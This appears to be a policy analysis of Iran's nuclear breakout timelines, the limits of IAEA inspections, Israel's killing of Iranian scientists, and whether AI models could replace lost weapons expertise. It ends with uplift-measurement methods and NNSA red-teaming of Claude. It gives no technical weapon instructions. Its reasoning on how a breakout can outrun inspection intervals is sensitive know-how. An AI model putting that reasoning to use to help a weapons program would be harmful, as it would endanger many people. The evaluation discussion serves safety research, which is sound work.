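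Once governments notice a breakout, they have to decide what to do and do it within the response margin, the time left before the breakout is complete. A slower program can leave a smaller margin than a faster one. If a program takes a year and nobody notices for eleven months, governments have at most one month to respond, whereas they have almost three if they notice a three-month program in its first week.

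Measuring the time left until a finished bomb can overstate how long a government has to stop one by force. Most planning for Iran has instead counted only the breakout time, which is the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. During that period, the government may have an enrichment plant to strike, but it may have no target once the uranium has been moved to a small workshop. Its last good chance may therefore come weeks or months before the weapon is ready.

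### Wohlstetter's warning and the monthly check

In the winter of 1976–77, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *Foreign Policy* that safeguards are useful only if they give governments time to act (Lewis, *Albert Wohlstetter on Proliferation*, 2009). He warned that within ten years or so many countries could come "within hours of a bomb without plainly violating their agreement" (reprinted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009).

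Getting fissile material was the main obstacle, and the rules let a state stockpile it for civil use while working on the other parts of a weapon. Suppliers even provided the material. Between mid-1968 and spring 1976, the United States exported 2,710 kg of highly enriched uranium to West Germany and 697 kg to Japan. Wohlstetter thought a state could legally get closer to exploding a plutonium bomb than the United States had been in the spring of 1947, when exploding one would have taken several days and a skilled team it didn't have.

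A threshold state could build up its stock of nuclear material before deciding whether to make a bomb, and then have very little left to do. Inspectors might find nothing missing on every visit and still be unable to warn anyone in time. Wohlstetter didn't think that every capable state would build a bomb, and he blamed earlier false alarms on forecasters who had neglected political will. He wanted suppliers to draw the line earlier, at any activity that would leave no time to respond.

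Wohlstetter was writing mainly about plutonium from power reactors, but his description also fits well the 60% enriched uranium that Iran accumulated under inspection, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't forbid such a stockpile.

The IAEA designed its inspection schedule to give a form of timely warning. Its 2001 safeguards glossary set the goal of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity within one month for highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and one year for natural and low-enriched uranium.

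These goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA assumes that the state already has the facilities, has tested its processes, and has made all the non-nuclear parts. On those assumptions, converting highly enriched uranium takes about one to three weeks, less than the month between checks. The agency kept these times in its 2022 edition, though it now plans inspections for each state individually. Inspectors can also miss something even when they arrive on time. In 2001 the agency designed its accounting checks for a detection probability of either 90% or 20%.

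### A one-week breakout with monthly inspections

Suppose inspectors visit a plant every 30 days and a breakout takes a week, as US officials estimated for Iran in early 2025. If the breakout starts just after a visit, the state has its weapon-grade uranium on day 7 and the inspectors find out on day 30. If it starts at a random time, the inspectors have about a 23% chance of arriving before it ends, with three or four days left on average.

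The table shows the time left before the material is ready if the state starts just after a visit, without allowing anything for confirmation.

| Time between inspections | One-year breakout | One-week breakout |
|---|---|---|
| A month | 48 weeks | 3 weeks too late |
| A week | 51 weeks | None |
| A day | Almost 52 weeks | 6 days |

When Iran was a year from breakout, it hardly mattered whether inspectors came daily or monthly, but if a breakout takes only a week, how often they visit determines whether they can give any warning.

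In practice, inspectors have had more than monthly visits to rely on. Under the interim deal of 2013, they had daily access to camera records at Natanz and Fordow. Richard Nephew, a former US official who worked on that deal, argued in a 2015 piece for Brookings that other governments would quickly notice if Iran threw out the inspectors or started installing thousands of stored centrifuges. That would cut detection time to about a day, leaving governments six days to find out what the move meant. A refusal to let inspectors in is alarming, but the IAEA treats it only as a possible sign of diversion.

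The state would still have to turn its uranium into a weapon. If it started that work on the same day and needed six months, and inspectors found the uranium missing on day 30, governments would have about five months to respond. If it had already finished its preparations and needed only the six to ten weeks that Albright and Burkhard allow for the last steps, governments would have about three to seven weeks. In both cases, inspectors would know the uranium was missing but not where it was.

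### Why the 2015 deal aimed for a year

During the nuclear talks with Iran, Colin Kahl, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS, defined an Iranian "breakout capability" as the ability to produce material for a bomb so quickly or secretly that other countries could not detect it and respond in time. A negotiator who accepts this definition has to estimate how long a response takes.

Robert Einhorn, a State Department adviser on nonproliferation until 2013, described the likely steps in a report for Brookings (2014). If the evidence was ambiguous, the IAEA and others would first try to clarify it. Governments would probably press Iran in private, then take the matter to the IAEA's Board and the UN Security Council, while the United States and others prepared sanctions of their own. This could take many months. Governments could skip some of these steps and use force, but Einhorn thought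 force would have more international support if they had tried everything else first.

Nobody showed that these steps add up to exactly a year. Einhorn wrote that there was "no definite answer" to how long breakout time should be. Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014) quotes him as expecting a minimum of six to twelve months, while Secretary of State Kerry suggested the administration would try for more than a year. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran, P5+1 Agree on Framework Deal*, the administration made one year its goal for the talks.

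Negotiators could also gain time by speeding up detection. JINSA, another Washington think tank, wrote in 2015 that the less a deal reversed Iran's progress, the stricter its monitoring would have to be. Iran's breakout time shrank after 2019, and its cooperation with inspectors declined from 2021. Both changes left less time to respond to a breakout.

### Six months to a bomb, with four of them hidden

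In February 2025, FDD described a scenario based on David Albright's estimate that a crude device would take six months to build. In the scenario, Iran does much of the engineering in the first four months while leaving its uranium where inspectors can see it. It then moves the uranium, which sets off an international alarm about two months before the device is ready.

Governments would have six months to act if intelligence agencies noticed the project on its first day, but two months if the agencies noticed only when the uranium moved. If the uranium disappeared just after a monthly inspection, governments would have about one month, and spending two weeks confirming the loss would leave them roughly two weeks. The two weeks for confirmation are an assumption, but Stricker (2025) similarly concludes in *Iran May Be on the Verge of a Nuclear Weapon* that the United States and Israel "may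 just have weeks" after the uranium goes missing. The two countries would also need to know exactly where Iran was building the weapon.

The first four months are hard to detect because much of the preparation for a weapon consists of calculations and laboratory work, some of which has other uses. Enrichment is more conspicuous because it requires centrifuges and uranium, which inspectors can count. Noronha (2024), in *Blocking the Breakout*, considers a weaponization program "far harder" to locate and destroy than an enrichment program because it can be spread across many places. The IAEA also has no routine mandate to look for weaponization work.

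Intelligence agencies sometimes detect work on a nuclear weapon. In August 2024 a spokesman for the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) said that US intelligence was "well-positioned" to detect active work on an Iranian bomb. US agencies had reportedly noticed suspicious simulations and metallurgy in Iran by about March of that year. But in May the State Department still reported that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed for a testable device, and ODNI did not drop its equivalent statement until July.

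The agencies therefore took about four months to change their public wording, as long as the whole hidden phase in Albright's scenario. They may have changed their minds sooner in private, since these reports follow a schedule. They still had not concluded that Iran was building a bomb.

Roberta Wohlstetter described this problem in her 1962 study of the attack on Pearl Harbor. She found that American officials had the relevant evidence, but it was mixed with a great deal of irrelevant evidence, and warnings that looked obvious afterwards had been ambiguous at the time.

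If AI or anything else speeds up weaponization, the effect on the response margin depends on which part becomes faster. The table applies two changes to the six-month scenario.

| When agencies notice | As estimated | Preparation 2 months shorter | Finishing 1 month shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first day | 6 months left | 4 months left | 5 months left |
| When the uranium moves | 2 months left | 2 months left | 1 month left |

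Faster preparation shortens the least visible part of the warning period, so agencies have fewer chances to notice a breakout before the uranium is moved. This makes no difference if they would have missed the hidden work anyway. But if they had a 10% chance of catching it each month, shortening the work from four months to two would lower their overall chance from about 34% to 19%.

A month saved in the finishing work reduces the chance of stopping a breakout more than a month saved earlier, because it shortens the time left after the alarm. It would halve the time remaining when the uranium is moved. But the finishing work needs real uranium and may be harder to speed up with advice or calculations.

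### Known plants and secret ones

A state that breaks out at a known plant can prepare legally, because the plant is allowed to exist. Other states will almost certainly notice soon after the breakout starts, and the state then has to finish before they react. A state that tries to sneak out using a secret plant may have years to work, but it can be caught at any time, and the discovery of the plant is clear evidence of a violation.

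In a Brookings report, Einhorn questions the common assumption that Iran would choose the secret route. Iran might be able to hide one small enrichment plant, but a fully secret program could also have to hide its own uranium supply, a conversion plant, a centrifuge workshop, and the movement of material between them. If each of these five elements had an independent 80% chance of escaping notice, the chance of all five doing so would be only about one in three. Iran had also failed to keep its plants at Natanz, Arak and Fordow secret.

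This argument was stronger in 2014 than it is now. Iran had no 60% uranium then, so a secret program would have had much more enrichment to do. By early 2025, the greater worry was that Iran would combine the two routes by taking highly enriched uranium from known sites and finishing the work in secret. That would need fewer hidden facilities and less time. Regular inspections would still have revealed the removal, but inspectors now have almost no access.

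Monitoring known plants also helps to expose secret ones. Nephew opposed a proposal to destroy Iran's stored centrifuges in 2015 because Iran would then have demanded a factory to make replacements, and legitimate production could have hidden signs of illegal production from intelligence analysts. He preferred to let Iran keep the old machines under monitoring, even though destroying them might have appeared to lengthen the breakout time.

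### Whether time matters if a response is certain

Einhorn thought a short breakout time might matter less if Iran expected others to catch it early and punish it very severely. Iran could never be sure how long it would have, because other governments might spend months on diplomacy or attack soon after detecting the breakout. If Iran expected an attack, even a one-week breakout could look too risky.

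Stopping a breakout, even one seen in time, depends on governments being ready to use force. Iran Watch's *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* argues that even the target of a one-year breakout time made sense only if backed by a threat of military action. Without that threat, a longer breakout time would mainly let governments observe the breakout for longer.

In a 2015 Washington Post article, reprinted by Derasat as *The Iran Time Bomb*, the former CIA director Michael Hayden, the former IAEA safeguards chief Olli Heinonen and the former State Department official Ray Takeyh argued that a long process would follow detection. US agencies and laboratories would take months to validate the evidence. The IAEA would then negotiate access with Iran for months, and the Security Council would need at least a few more. If each stage took three months, only three months of a one-year breakout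 time would remain for new sanctions to hurt Iran's economy. The three men also expected Iran to cheat in small steps, none serious enough to provoke a crisis.

Later events support their view of the formal process. After finding Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, the IAEA's Board took fifteen months to report the finding to the Security Council, where Russia and China can still veto any action. The case is unusual because war and negotiations took place in those months. Governments that went through all these steps would be too late to stop a breakout lasting a week, and probably too late to stop one lasting a year.

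Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh also doubted that the United States would use force, since it had never done so in response to an arms-control violation. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants after Israel had attacked, but neither country was responding to a detected breakout. US intelligence had judged that Iran was not building a weapon, and inspectors were still visiting the plants.

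Attacking before a breakout avoids the need to detect one in time, but increases the risk of attacking a state that would never have built a bomb. Governments can reduce that risk by waiting for better evidence, but with a one-week breakout and monthly inspections, Iran could have had the material for its first bomb about three weeks before an inspection provided that evidence.

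## Nuclear know-how, the killing of scientists and AI as a replacement

In June 2025 Israel killed Iranian scientists as well as bombing nuclear plants. An Israeli commander who helped plan the killings told Frontline's documentary *Strike on Iran* (2026) that knowledge is "the core asset of any weaponization program". If so, losing these experts should have slowed what was already the slowest part of Iran's work. An AI model that could supply their expertise might then undo some of the damage without anyone rebuilding a plant. Both effects depend on how much of the scientists' knowledge existed only in their heads.

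### What the blueprints leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and pass on in person, and that written instructions don't fully convey. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who applied it to nuclear weapons, define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*.

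*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper version of an academic article by Mackenzie and Spinardi, argues that the world could lose the practical skills needed to build nuclear weapons, contrary to the common claim that they can't be uninvented. In their view, the ability to make a bomb belongs to people and teams who have practised it. If those people retire or die before training successors, the next team inherits the documents but has to rediscover much of the skill.

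The most telling evidence comes from teams that had all the documents and still struggled. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, describes the second US weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. Its designers could read everything that Los Alamos, the first laboratory, had written down, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to bring down the tower holding the device. The comparison is imperfect, because the Livermore designers were deliberately trying something new, and Los Alamos might also have failed with an unfamiliar design.

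The Soviet Union had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a spy inside the American project, and Britain had Fuchs himself, yet both had trouble copying the American device. The Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. A lack of skill can't explain all of that time, since the Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry.

US laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, according to Dennis, and even at the height of the Cold War only about 50 people had reached that level. Designers spend those years acquiring what they call judgment, the ability to tell how much a seemingly minor change will matter. Some of it comes from comparing computer predictions with real explosions. Between 10% and 30% of US nuclear tests served to check the computer programs, and designers were often happy if a result came within 25% of the prediction.

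Several countries have nevertheless built a bomb with little outside help. The Manhattan Project's staff had never made a nuclear weapon, but they had skills from neighbouring fields such as metallurgy, electronics and experimental physics, and learned the rest as they went. India and Israel seem to have drawn on their civil nuclear programs in a similar way. South Africa assembled its first device in the same month that it had enough uranium. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s test in which three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons designed one on paper for the Livermore laboratory, using unclassified sources.

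These cases refute the strongest version of the tacit knowledge thesis, that a country can't build a bomb unless someone experienced teaches it. They are compatible with a weaker version. South Africa's engineers needed almost eight more years to produce a model they trusted, and the three physicists never had to build anything. Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", not a show stopper. A program without it will probably fail more often early on, cost more and take longer.

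Documents and equipment are also less useful to a state that has nobody who can use them. Dennis thinks the bomb design that China reportedly gave Pakistan had little effect on how fast Pakistan built a bomb. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing weapons, but it is unclear who in Libya could have run it.

What counts as tacit knowledge changes over time. When PCR, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine for it. Equipment can replace a skill once many people use that skill and someone can make money by simplifying it. Nuclear weapons have had few builders and no open market, so this has probably happened much less for weapons work than for the general engineering it relies on.

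### The attacks on scientists

Governments have targeted nuclear scientists since the Second World War, when the United States planned to kidnap or kill a German atomic scientist (Tobey, 2012, *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*). *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, by the political scientists Jordan and Whitlark, draws on nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist. At least four countries did this, targeting nine national programs.

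| When | Victims | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Yahya El-Mashad, an Egyptian engineer working for Iraq, killed in Paris; home and firm of the Italian engineer Mario Fiorelli bombed | Suspicion fell on Israel's Mossad |
| 2010–2012 | Masoud Alimohammadi, Majid Shahriari, Darioush Rezaeinejad and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan killed; Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani survived | Widely attributed to Israel, which made no claim |
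| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh killed | Iran blamed Israel, which made no claim |
| June 2025 | At least 14 scientists killed | Israel claimed the attacks |
| February–March 2026 | Current and former heads of Iran's weapons research organization killed, and other scientists by Israel's account | Israel claimed the attacks |

The 1980 bombing was allegedly a warning to Europeans who were helping Iraq. The National Interest's *Israel Tried to 'Eliminate' Iran's Nuclear Program By Killing Scientists* (2019) describes the first killing in the Iranian series, that of Alimohammadi outside his Tehran home on January 12, 2010. In January 2012, attackers on a motorcycle killed Roshan by attaching a bomb to his car. According to Zero Day's *Going Nuclear*, an Iranian official revealed that Roshan managed the Natanz enrichment site and bought special equipment for the program. Attackers used a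 remote-controlled machine gun to kill Fakhrizadeh, whom many regard as the program's architect.

Counts of the earlier deaths differ. Jordan and Whitlark count ten scientists killed between 2007 and the June 2025 war. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six before that war. The institute includes only people it associates with nuclear weapons work, while Jordan and Whitlark include anyone involved in the nuclear program.

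The attacks of June 2025 were much larger, and Israel announced them itself. Its military, the IDF (2025), said it had killed nine senior scientists in its opening strikes on June 13. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, later put the total at 14 or more, according to Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025). The institute found 19 names, not all of them known weapons scientists. Eleven were on a list published by the IDF. The other eight names came from Iranian media reports, and little is publicly known about these people. The institute couldn't link them to Iran's weapons organizations, though it says one had done some work relevant to nuclear weapons. One was the wife of a scientist on the list, and another was an AI expert who may have died only because the building next door exploded.

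All eleven on the list had worked at or with SPND, the defence research organization that many see as the successor to the Amad Plan, the weapons program that Iran halted in 2003. Nine could be traced to the Amad Plan itself, and six were senior managers at SPND.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the new war, Israel killed the head of SPND, Hossein Jabal Amelian, and a former head, Reza Mozaffari-Nia, according to the IDF (2026). On March 12, Prime Minister Netanyahu said that Israeli attacks had killed top nuclear scientists (AP, *Netanyahu says Israeli strikes have killed top nuclear scientists*). He later spoke of "two more" (Defense Mirror, *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days*, 2026). These statements don't provide a reliable count of the scientists killed in 2026.

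### What the killings delayed

Zarka said the deaths in June 2025 had set the program back "quite a number of years". Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's civil nuclear agency, told Frontline the deaths had "zero impact" because the dead were university lecturers who didn't work for his organization. That is a weak argument, since Israel said it had killed them for their work on weapons, which isn't the agency's responsibility. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five scientists, was more candid, saying the gap would take time to fill.

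Outside experts mostly expect a delay that Iran can overcome. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former US diplomat, told the Associated Press that the replacements might be "in maybe the next league down" but would eventually finish the work. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear weapons analyst, thinks the uranium matters most because the rest is "reasonably well-known". In March 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, did not believe that even the war could eliminate the program entirely, according to Michigan Public (2026).

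The Institute for Science and International Security expects more lasting damage. It considers the earlier killings isolated losses that Iran could manage, but in June 2025 Israel killed many experienced people at once. The program was secretive, so probably only a few people knew how all of its parts fitted together. Israel also destroyed weapons-related workshops and a copy of the program's archive. It threatened other scientists with death if they worked on weapons, and offered rewards to informants. The institute's David Albright told Reuters that knowledge can't be bombed, "but know-how certainly can be destroyed", as quoted in the Miami Herald.

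According to US intelligence estimates, the killings and the bombing of June 2025 together added three to nine months to the time Iran would need for a bomb, so the killings alone can't have added more than nine. Zarka's "number of years" doesn't fit this estimate. The estimate also didn't change after Israel killed the two SPND chiefs in 2026, although the sources attributed this mainly to the choice of bombing targets and didn't discuss those deaths.

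In May 2026 the institute disputed the US figure, judging that Iran had a low chance of completing a weapon even within one to two years (Vilches Arguello, *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). The institute based this largely on satellite images of destroyed buildings, which are good evidence about workshops but can't show who is still able to work.

The two assessments may conflict less than the institute thinks. The US figure could be the time Iran would need if its first attempt went well, while the institute is estimating the odds of success. Losing experienced people may affect the odds more than the schedule. Suppose each attempt at a working device succeeds with probability p, and each failure costs R months. Then, on average:

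extra time from failures = R × (1 − p) ÷ p

If each failure sets Iran back six months, failures add an average of six weeks when the chance of success is 80%, six months when it is 50%, and 14 months when it is 30%. These numbers are illustrative. The formula ignores what a team learns from its failures, which would shorten the delay. It also assumes that Iran can keep trying, but a failed nuclear test uses up a bomb's worth of uranium. If Iran could recover only a tenth of its uranium enriched to 60%, it would have enough for about one attempt.

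Nobody has separated the effect of the killings from the effects of everything else that happened to Iran's program. Between 2010 and 2012, sabotage damaged centrifuges, and sanctions made equipment harder to buy. In November 2011, an explosion at a missile site killed more than thirty Revolutionary Guards, including a general described as the architect of the missile program. Iran called the explosion an accident. In June 2025, strikes hit the scientists, their workshops and some of their records within two weeks.

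It is also unclear what the earlier killings could have delayed. US intelligence believed that Iran had stopped its organized weapons work in 2003. If so, Iran had no date for a bomb to push back, and the killings of 2010 to 2012 could only have lengthened the time it would need if it ever decided to build one. Patrick Clawson of the Washington Institute saw another purpose at the time. The American Nuclear Society's *Covert bombing kills another Iranian nuclear scientist* cites him as saying that the attacks had a chilling effect on the nuclear workforce without provoking a nationalist reaction. Intimidation could slow a program even if every victim had a capable deputy. But it didn't stop Abbasi-Davani, who survived a bombing in 2010, became head of Iran's atomic energy organization the next year, and died in the strikes of June 2025.

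Jordan and Whitlark conclude from their wider data that such attacks may delay a program but are unlikely to end one, and could make a government want the bomb more. The nearly 100 cases come from only nine programs, most of which also faced other kinds of pressure, so there are few independent examples. Tobey sees these attacks as products of desperation. If governments attack scientists mainly when a program already looks dangerous, the programs they attack will differ from the ones they leave alone, which makes comparison harder still.

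Iraq's program grew after the attacks of 1980. Israel bombed its reactor the next year, and Iraq went on to build the secret enrichment program that inspectors missed. Iran reacted faster to Fakhrizadeh's death. Within a week, its parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment and less monitoring, which led Iran to cut IAEA monitoring in February 2021. The law's main stated reason was US sanctions, so the killing probably sped up its passage rather than caused it. Even so, any delay Israel achieved in Iran's weapons work came with a loss of information about its enrichment.

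Scientists under threat may also leave and take their skills with them. WWBL carried a warning from the arms control analyst Kelsey Davenport that some might sell their expertise to other states or to groups seeking nuclear weapons.

### Whether the scientists were lawful targets

International humanitarian law forbids the deliberate killing of civilians, but this protection may not apply to scientists who belong to the armed forces or take a direct part in hostilities. Zarka defended the killings by saying that Israel had targeted these people for their personal part in making a weapon, not for knowing physics. The political scientist Steven David agreed that they were legitimate targets, because they were helping a government that calls for Israel's elimination acquire the means to achieve it. Laurie Blank, a specialist in humanitarian law, said it was too early to judge without knowing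 what each scientist did and what intelligence Israel had.

The defence is harder to sustain if US intelligence was right that Iran wasn't building a weapon in 2025. A scientist who worked on the Amad Plan twenty years earlier isn't necessarily working on a bomb now. Israel disagreed with the US assessment and said the scientists were still developing their weapons know-how. It hasn't published enough evidence about individual scientists for outsiders to check that claim.

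Podvig asked where this reasoning stops, and whether physics students would be next. In an earlier article, *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists*, Hecker and Milani call threats against scientists "morally indefensible" whoever makes them. They argue that the world needs such experts to cooperate in dealing with nuclear dangers.

The attacks also killed people who had nothing to do with the program. The Israeli commander said planners had done everything possible to limit such deaths. But the strike on the physicist Mohammad Tehranchi's apartment killed the daughter, son-in-law and grandson of Iraj Rasooli, a microbiologist living three floors below. Another strike, on the scientist Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, killed nine people and injured 33, according to a local official cited by Airwars. An earlier attack had killed Saber's 17-year-old son.

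### The case for AI as a substitute

Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that AI could reduce the need for experts like these. Companies train language models to be good at science in general because that is profitable, so a model can learn things relevant to weapons without anyone intending it. It could guide less experienced staff through work that used to require veterans. In the worst case they consider, the best models would rival an entire weapons design team within a few years. They accept that models are often narrower and less reliable than human researchers, and that materials and physics would still limit a program.

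The political scientist Alexander Montgomery expects states to struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programs, as they have in the past. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is already in general use, so states will probably have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobby drone racers became the core of the army's drone operations.

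That comparison supports a more modest claim than Allison and Herzog's. The drone racers already had the skill the army needed, from long practice. Their example suggests that a technology spreads quickly where skilled people are available, not that it can replace them. Allison and Herzog base their argument mainly on the general progress of AI models. They don't report an experiment in which a model taught someone a skill that no expert had written down.

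MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge helps to locate the disagreement. Some tacit knowledge "has not been" written down, perhaps because it was secret or nobody bothered, and a capable model might work much of it out from related fields. Other tacit knowledge perhaps "cannot be" written down, and a person has to acquire it by doing the work. Nobody outside Iran's program knows how much of the dead scientists' knowledge was of each kind, but their expertise can be broken down into parts that a model could replace to different degrees.

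**Written knowledge** is the easiest part to replace, and also the part Iran is least likely to have lost. A new recruit can learn from textbooks and scientific papers much faster with a model than with a library alone. But three physicists with a library produced a design in the 1960s, and Iran has had far more to work with. A model can't recover unpublished results from Iran's own experiments if every copy is gone. Its most valuable contribution here may be helping newcomers make sense of any copies that survive.

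**Judgment about results** is harder to assess. Much of it is noticing when a result looks wrong, and a good model may do this as well as many physicists. But American designers trusted their predictions because they had compared them with real tests, and most of those test results are secret. Without them, Iran could get an answer from a model but wouldn't know how far to trust it. The Iranian scientists who were killed had never seen their country test a bomb either, so Iran lost less in this respect than an American laboratory would have. But they remembered decades of Iranian work, no doubt including why some of it had failed. To replace that memory, a model would need the records, and probably a colleague who knew which of them were reliable.

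Advice helps least with **hands-on skill**. A model can explain a procedure and suggest why an attempt went wrong, which might save some attempts. But staff still need practice, and each attempt takes time, equipment and material. Iran seems to have valued in-person teaching. According to Dennis, who relies on a 2011 IAEA report, it appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor. A state that can hire such a person may not need a model for this, and Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* lists Russia as an outside source of expertise.

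**Leadership of a large project** may be the expertise Iran lost most of, since six of the eleven on Israel's list were senior managers and Israel has since killed two heads of SPND. Dennis thinks Leslie Groves was an inspired choice by the US Army to run the Manhattan Project because he had already built the Pentagon and could coordinate staff and suppliers across a continent. A model could take over much of the planning and record-keeping, but the head of a secret program also has to win money and protection from political leaders and decide whom to trust. That depends partly on standing and personal relationships, which Iran's leaders are unlikely to transfer to software. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching* points out that the strikes of February 2026 also killed people above the scientists, including Ali Khamenei, who had the final say on weapons policy. No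 technical adviser, human or AI, could replace such leaders.

### Why survivors and records probably matter more

The Israeli commander said planners had mapped about 100 scientists and picked the most valuable as targets. Even if all 19 people on the institute's longer list were among those 100, about 80 would have survived the June war. Jordan and Whitlark think there may be thousands more scientists working in Iran. Most of them wouldn't know how to build a weapon, and the survivors are presumably less capable on average than the people Israel selected. But unlike an AI model, a deputy who worked beside one of the dead for ten years has seen how that person handled problems.

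The scientists who were killed had also spent years preparing for others to replace them. The institute cites Iranian records from August and September 2003, when the leaders of the Amad Plan met to decide how to shrink the program without losing its abilities. Tehranchi called for a policy of documenting all past work, and Alimohammadi wanted to gather the scientific records and keep the best staff. Ten of the eleven scientists on Israel's list held university posts, and the institute says the secret program could recruit from the universities. Frontline reports that Iran has also pushed hard for a decade or more to train younger people in theoretical physics and nuclear work. The average age of the eleven was 60, so Iran would have had to replace many of them soon anyway.

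This evidence counts against the institute's own conclusion that much of the essential knowledge died with the scientists, at least for work done before 2003. The institute's argument is stronger for recent work, because Iran had more reason to keep that work out of documents after Israel seized many of the old ones in 2018. In an Institute for Science and International Security discussion in December 2025, Albright said the program was relatively small and a lot of the information was in people's heads. The copy of the archive that Israel destroyed in Tehran may or may not have been the last one in Iran.

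For Iran, AI looks more useful for training new scientists than for replacing the ones who were killed. If training a designer takes ten years and a model halves that, it still takes five years, whereas a surviving deputy can take over at once. A model would save more time if the replacement already knew most of the job and needed help only with the rest. A state with no experienced people would have more to learn from AI, but it would also lack the survivors and records that make a model's advice easier to check and use.

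Fear could change this calculation. Israel threatened far more scientists than it killed, and a survivor who refuses to work on weapons is as much of a loss to the program as a scientist who was killed. If the threats keep most of the 80 or so away, Iran would have to rely on fewer, less experienced people, and an AI model that helped each of them do more would be more useful to it.

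## Tests and expert assessments of AI help to weapons programs

Researchers could partly test whether AI could help Iran's remaining weapons scientists by giving two groups of physicists the same task, letting only one group use a model, and comparing the results. No such experiment on nuclear weapons work appears to be public. The public evidence consists of a US government testing program whose findings are secret, company reports on misuse, and several expert reviews, some of which are about terrorists rather than states.

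### How to measure uplift

Uplift is the improvement in speed or chance of success that AI gives over what a program could do without it. Measuring it requires a comparison group. In a randomized trial, everyone gets the same task and a random half of the participants get the model. Researchers can then calculate two things:

- gain in success = success rate with AI − success rate without AI
- time saved = average time without AI − average time with AI

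Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, uses a similar idea when it investigates misuse of them. In its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, investigators try to judge how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have caused without it. But they see only what the person did with AI, so they have to guess the rest.

The result of a trial also depends on what the comparison group can use. Scientists in a state program have experienced colleagues, a library and engineering software, and they can run an openly available model on their own computers. An AI company deciding whether to release a new model wants to know how much it adds to existing models, while a government estimating how fast Iran could build a bomb wants to know how much AI of any kind adds. If older models already provide most of the help, a new model could add almost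 nothing even though AI as a whole saves the program months.

### Why a test on novices says little about a state

Suppose novices complete a task 5% of the time on their own and 25% of the time with a model. Experienced physicists complete it 90% of the time on their own and 92% with the model, but the model cuts their time from ten weeks to seven. A trial on novices would show a fivefold improvement in success, which a state can't get because its physicists usually succeed without the model. The trial also wouldn't measure the three weeks saved, which is the result that matters to a government trying to stop the program.

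A novice trial can also underestimate how much a model would help a state. Novices may not know what to ask, and they can't easily tell a good answer from a plausible mistake. A physicist can check the answers and throw out the bad ones, so a model that is right only half the time might be quite useful to an expert even if it is useless to a novice.

Anthropic separates novices from experts in its assessments of biological weapons. Its evaluations showed that models from 2025 were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so the company aimed its safeguards mostly at novices. Anthropic now says it can't give the same assurance about its current models. This applies to biology, where the materials are easier to get, and the models may not help nuclear physicists as much. But it shows that a developer can't determine how much a model helps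 experts by testing only novices.

The trial would be hard to run on experts because no country is likely to have enough weapons designers. If experts' times on a task typically vary by about half the average, researchers would need roughly 100 experts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% time saving. Even the United States had only about 50 weapons designers at the height of the Cold War.

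Researchers would need fewer people if each expert did similar tasks with and without the model. They could also recruit ordinary physicists and engineers for unclassified tasks that resemble parts of weapons work. The unclassified tasks would provide good evidence about the general engineering in a weapons program, but weaker evidence about the tacit judgment that designers acquire over years, which AI may struggle to supply.

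### The US government's tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Claude since April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency started with Claude 3 Sonnet and was due to continue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until February 2025. NNSA staff did red teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave, to find out whether people could use Claude for harmful purposes such as developing weapons.

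The tests took place in a top secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. Secrecy is needed because testers must know how real weapons work to recognize a dangerous answer, and an expert's questions could themselves reveal secrets. For the same reasons, a private company can't do this kind of testing alone.

The findings are not public. Anthropic's account of the partnership describes only how it worked. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report released with the model in May 2025, the company said that it doesn't publish the results and that NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic may therefore not know exactly what its models got right.

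Even the full findings might not show how AI affects breakout timelines. Red teaming, as Anthropic and Axios describe it, has no comparison group, so it can show whether a model will give out information that NNSA considers dangerous, but not how many months that information would save. Even if NNSA found that Claude disclosed nothing sensitive, the model could still save a weapons program a lot of time on ordinary programming, engineering and reading. If Claude did disclose something sensitive, a state that had already worked it out for itself would gain nothing from the disclosure.

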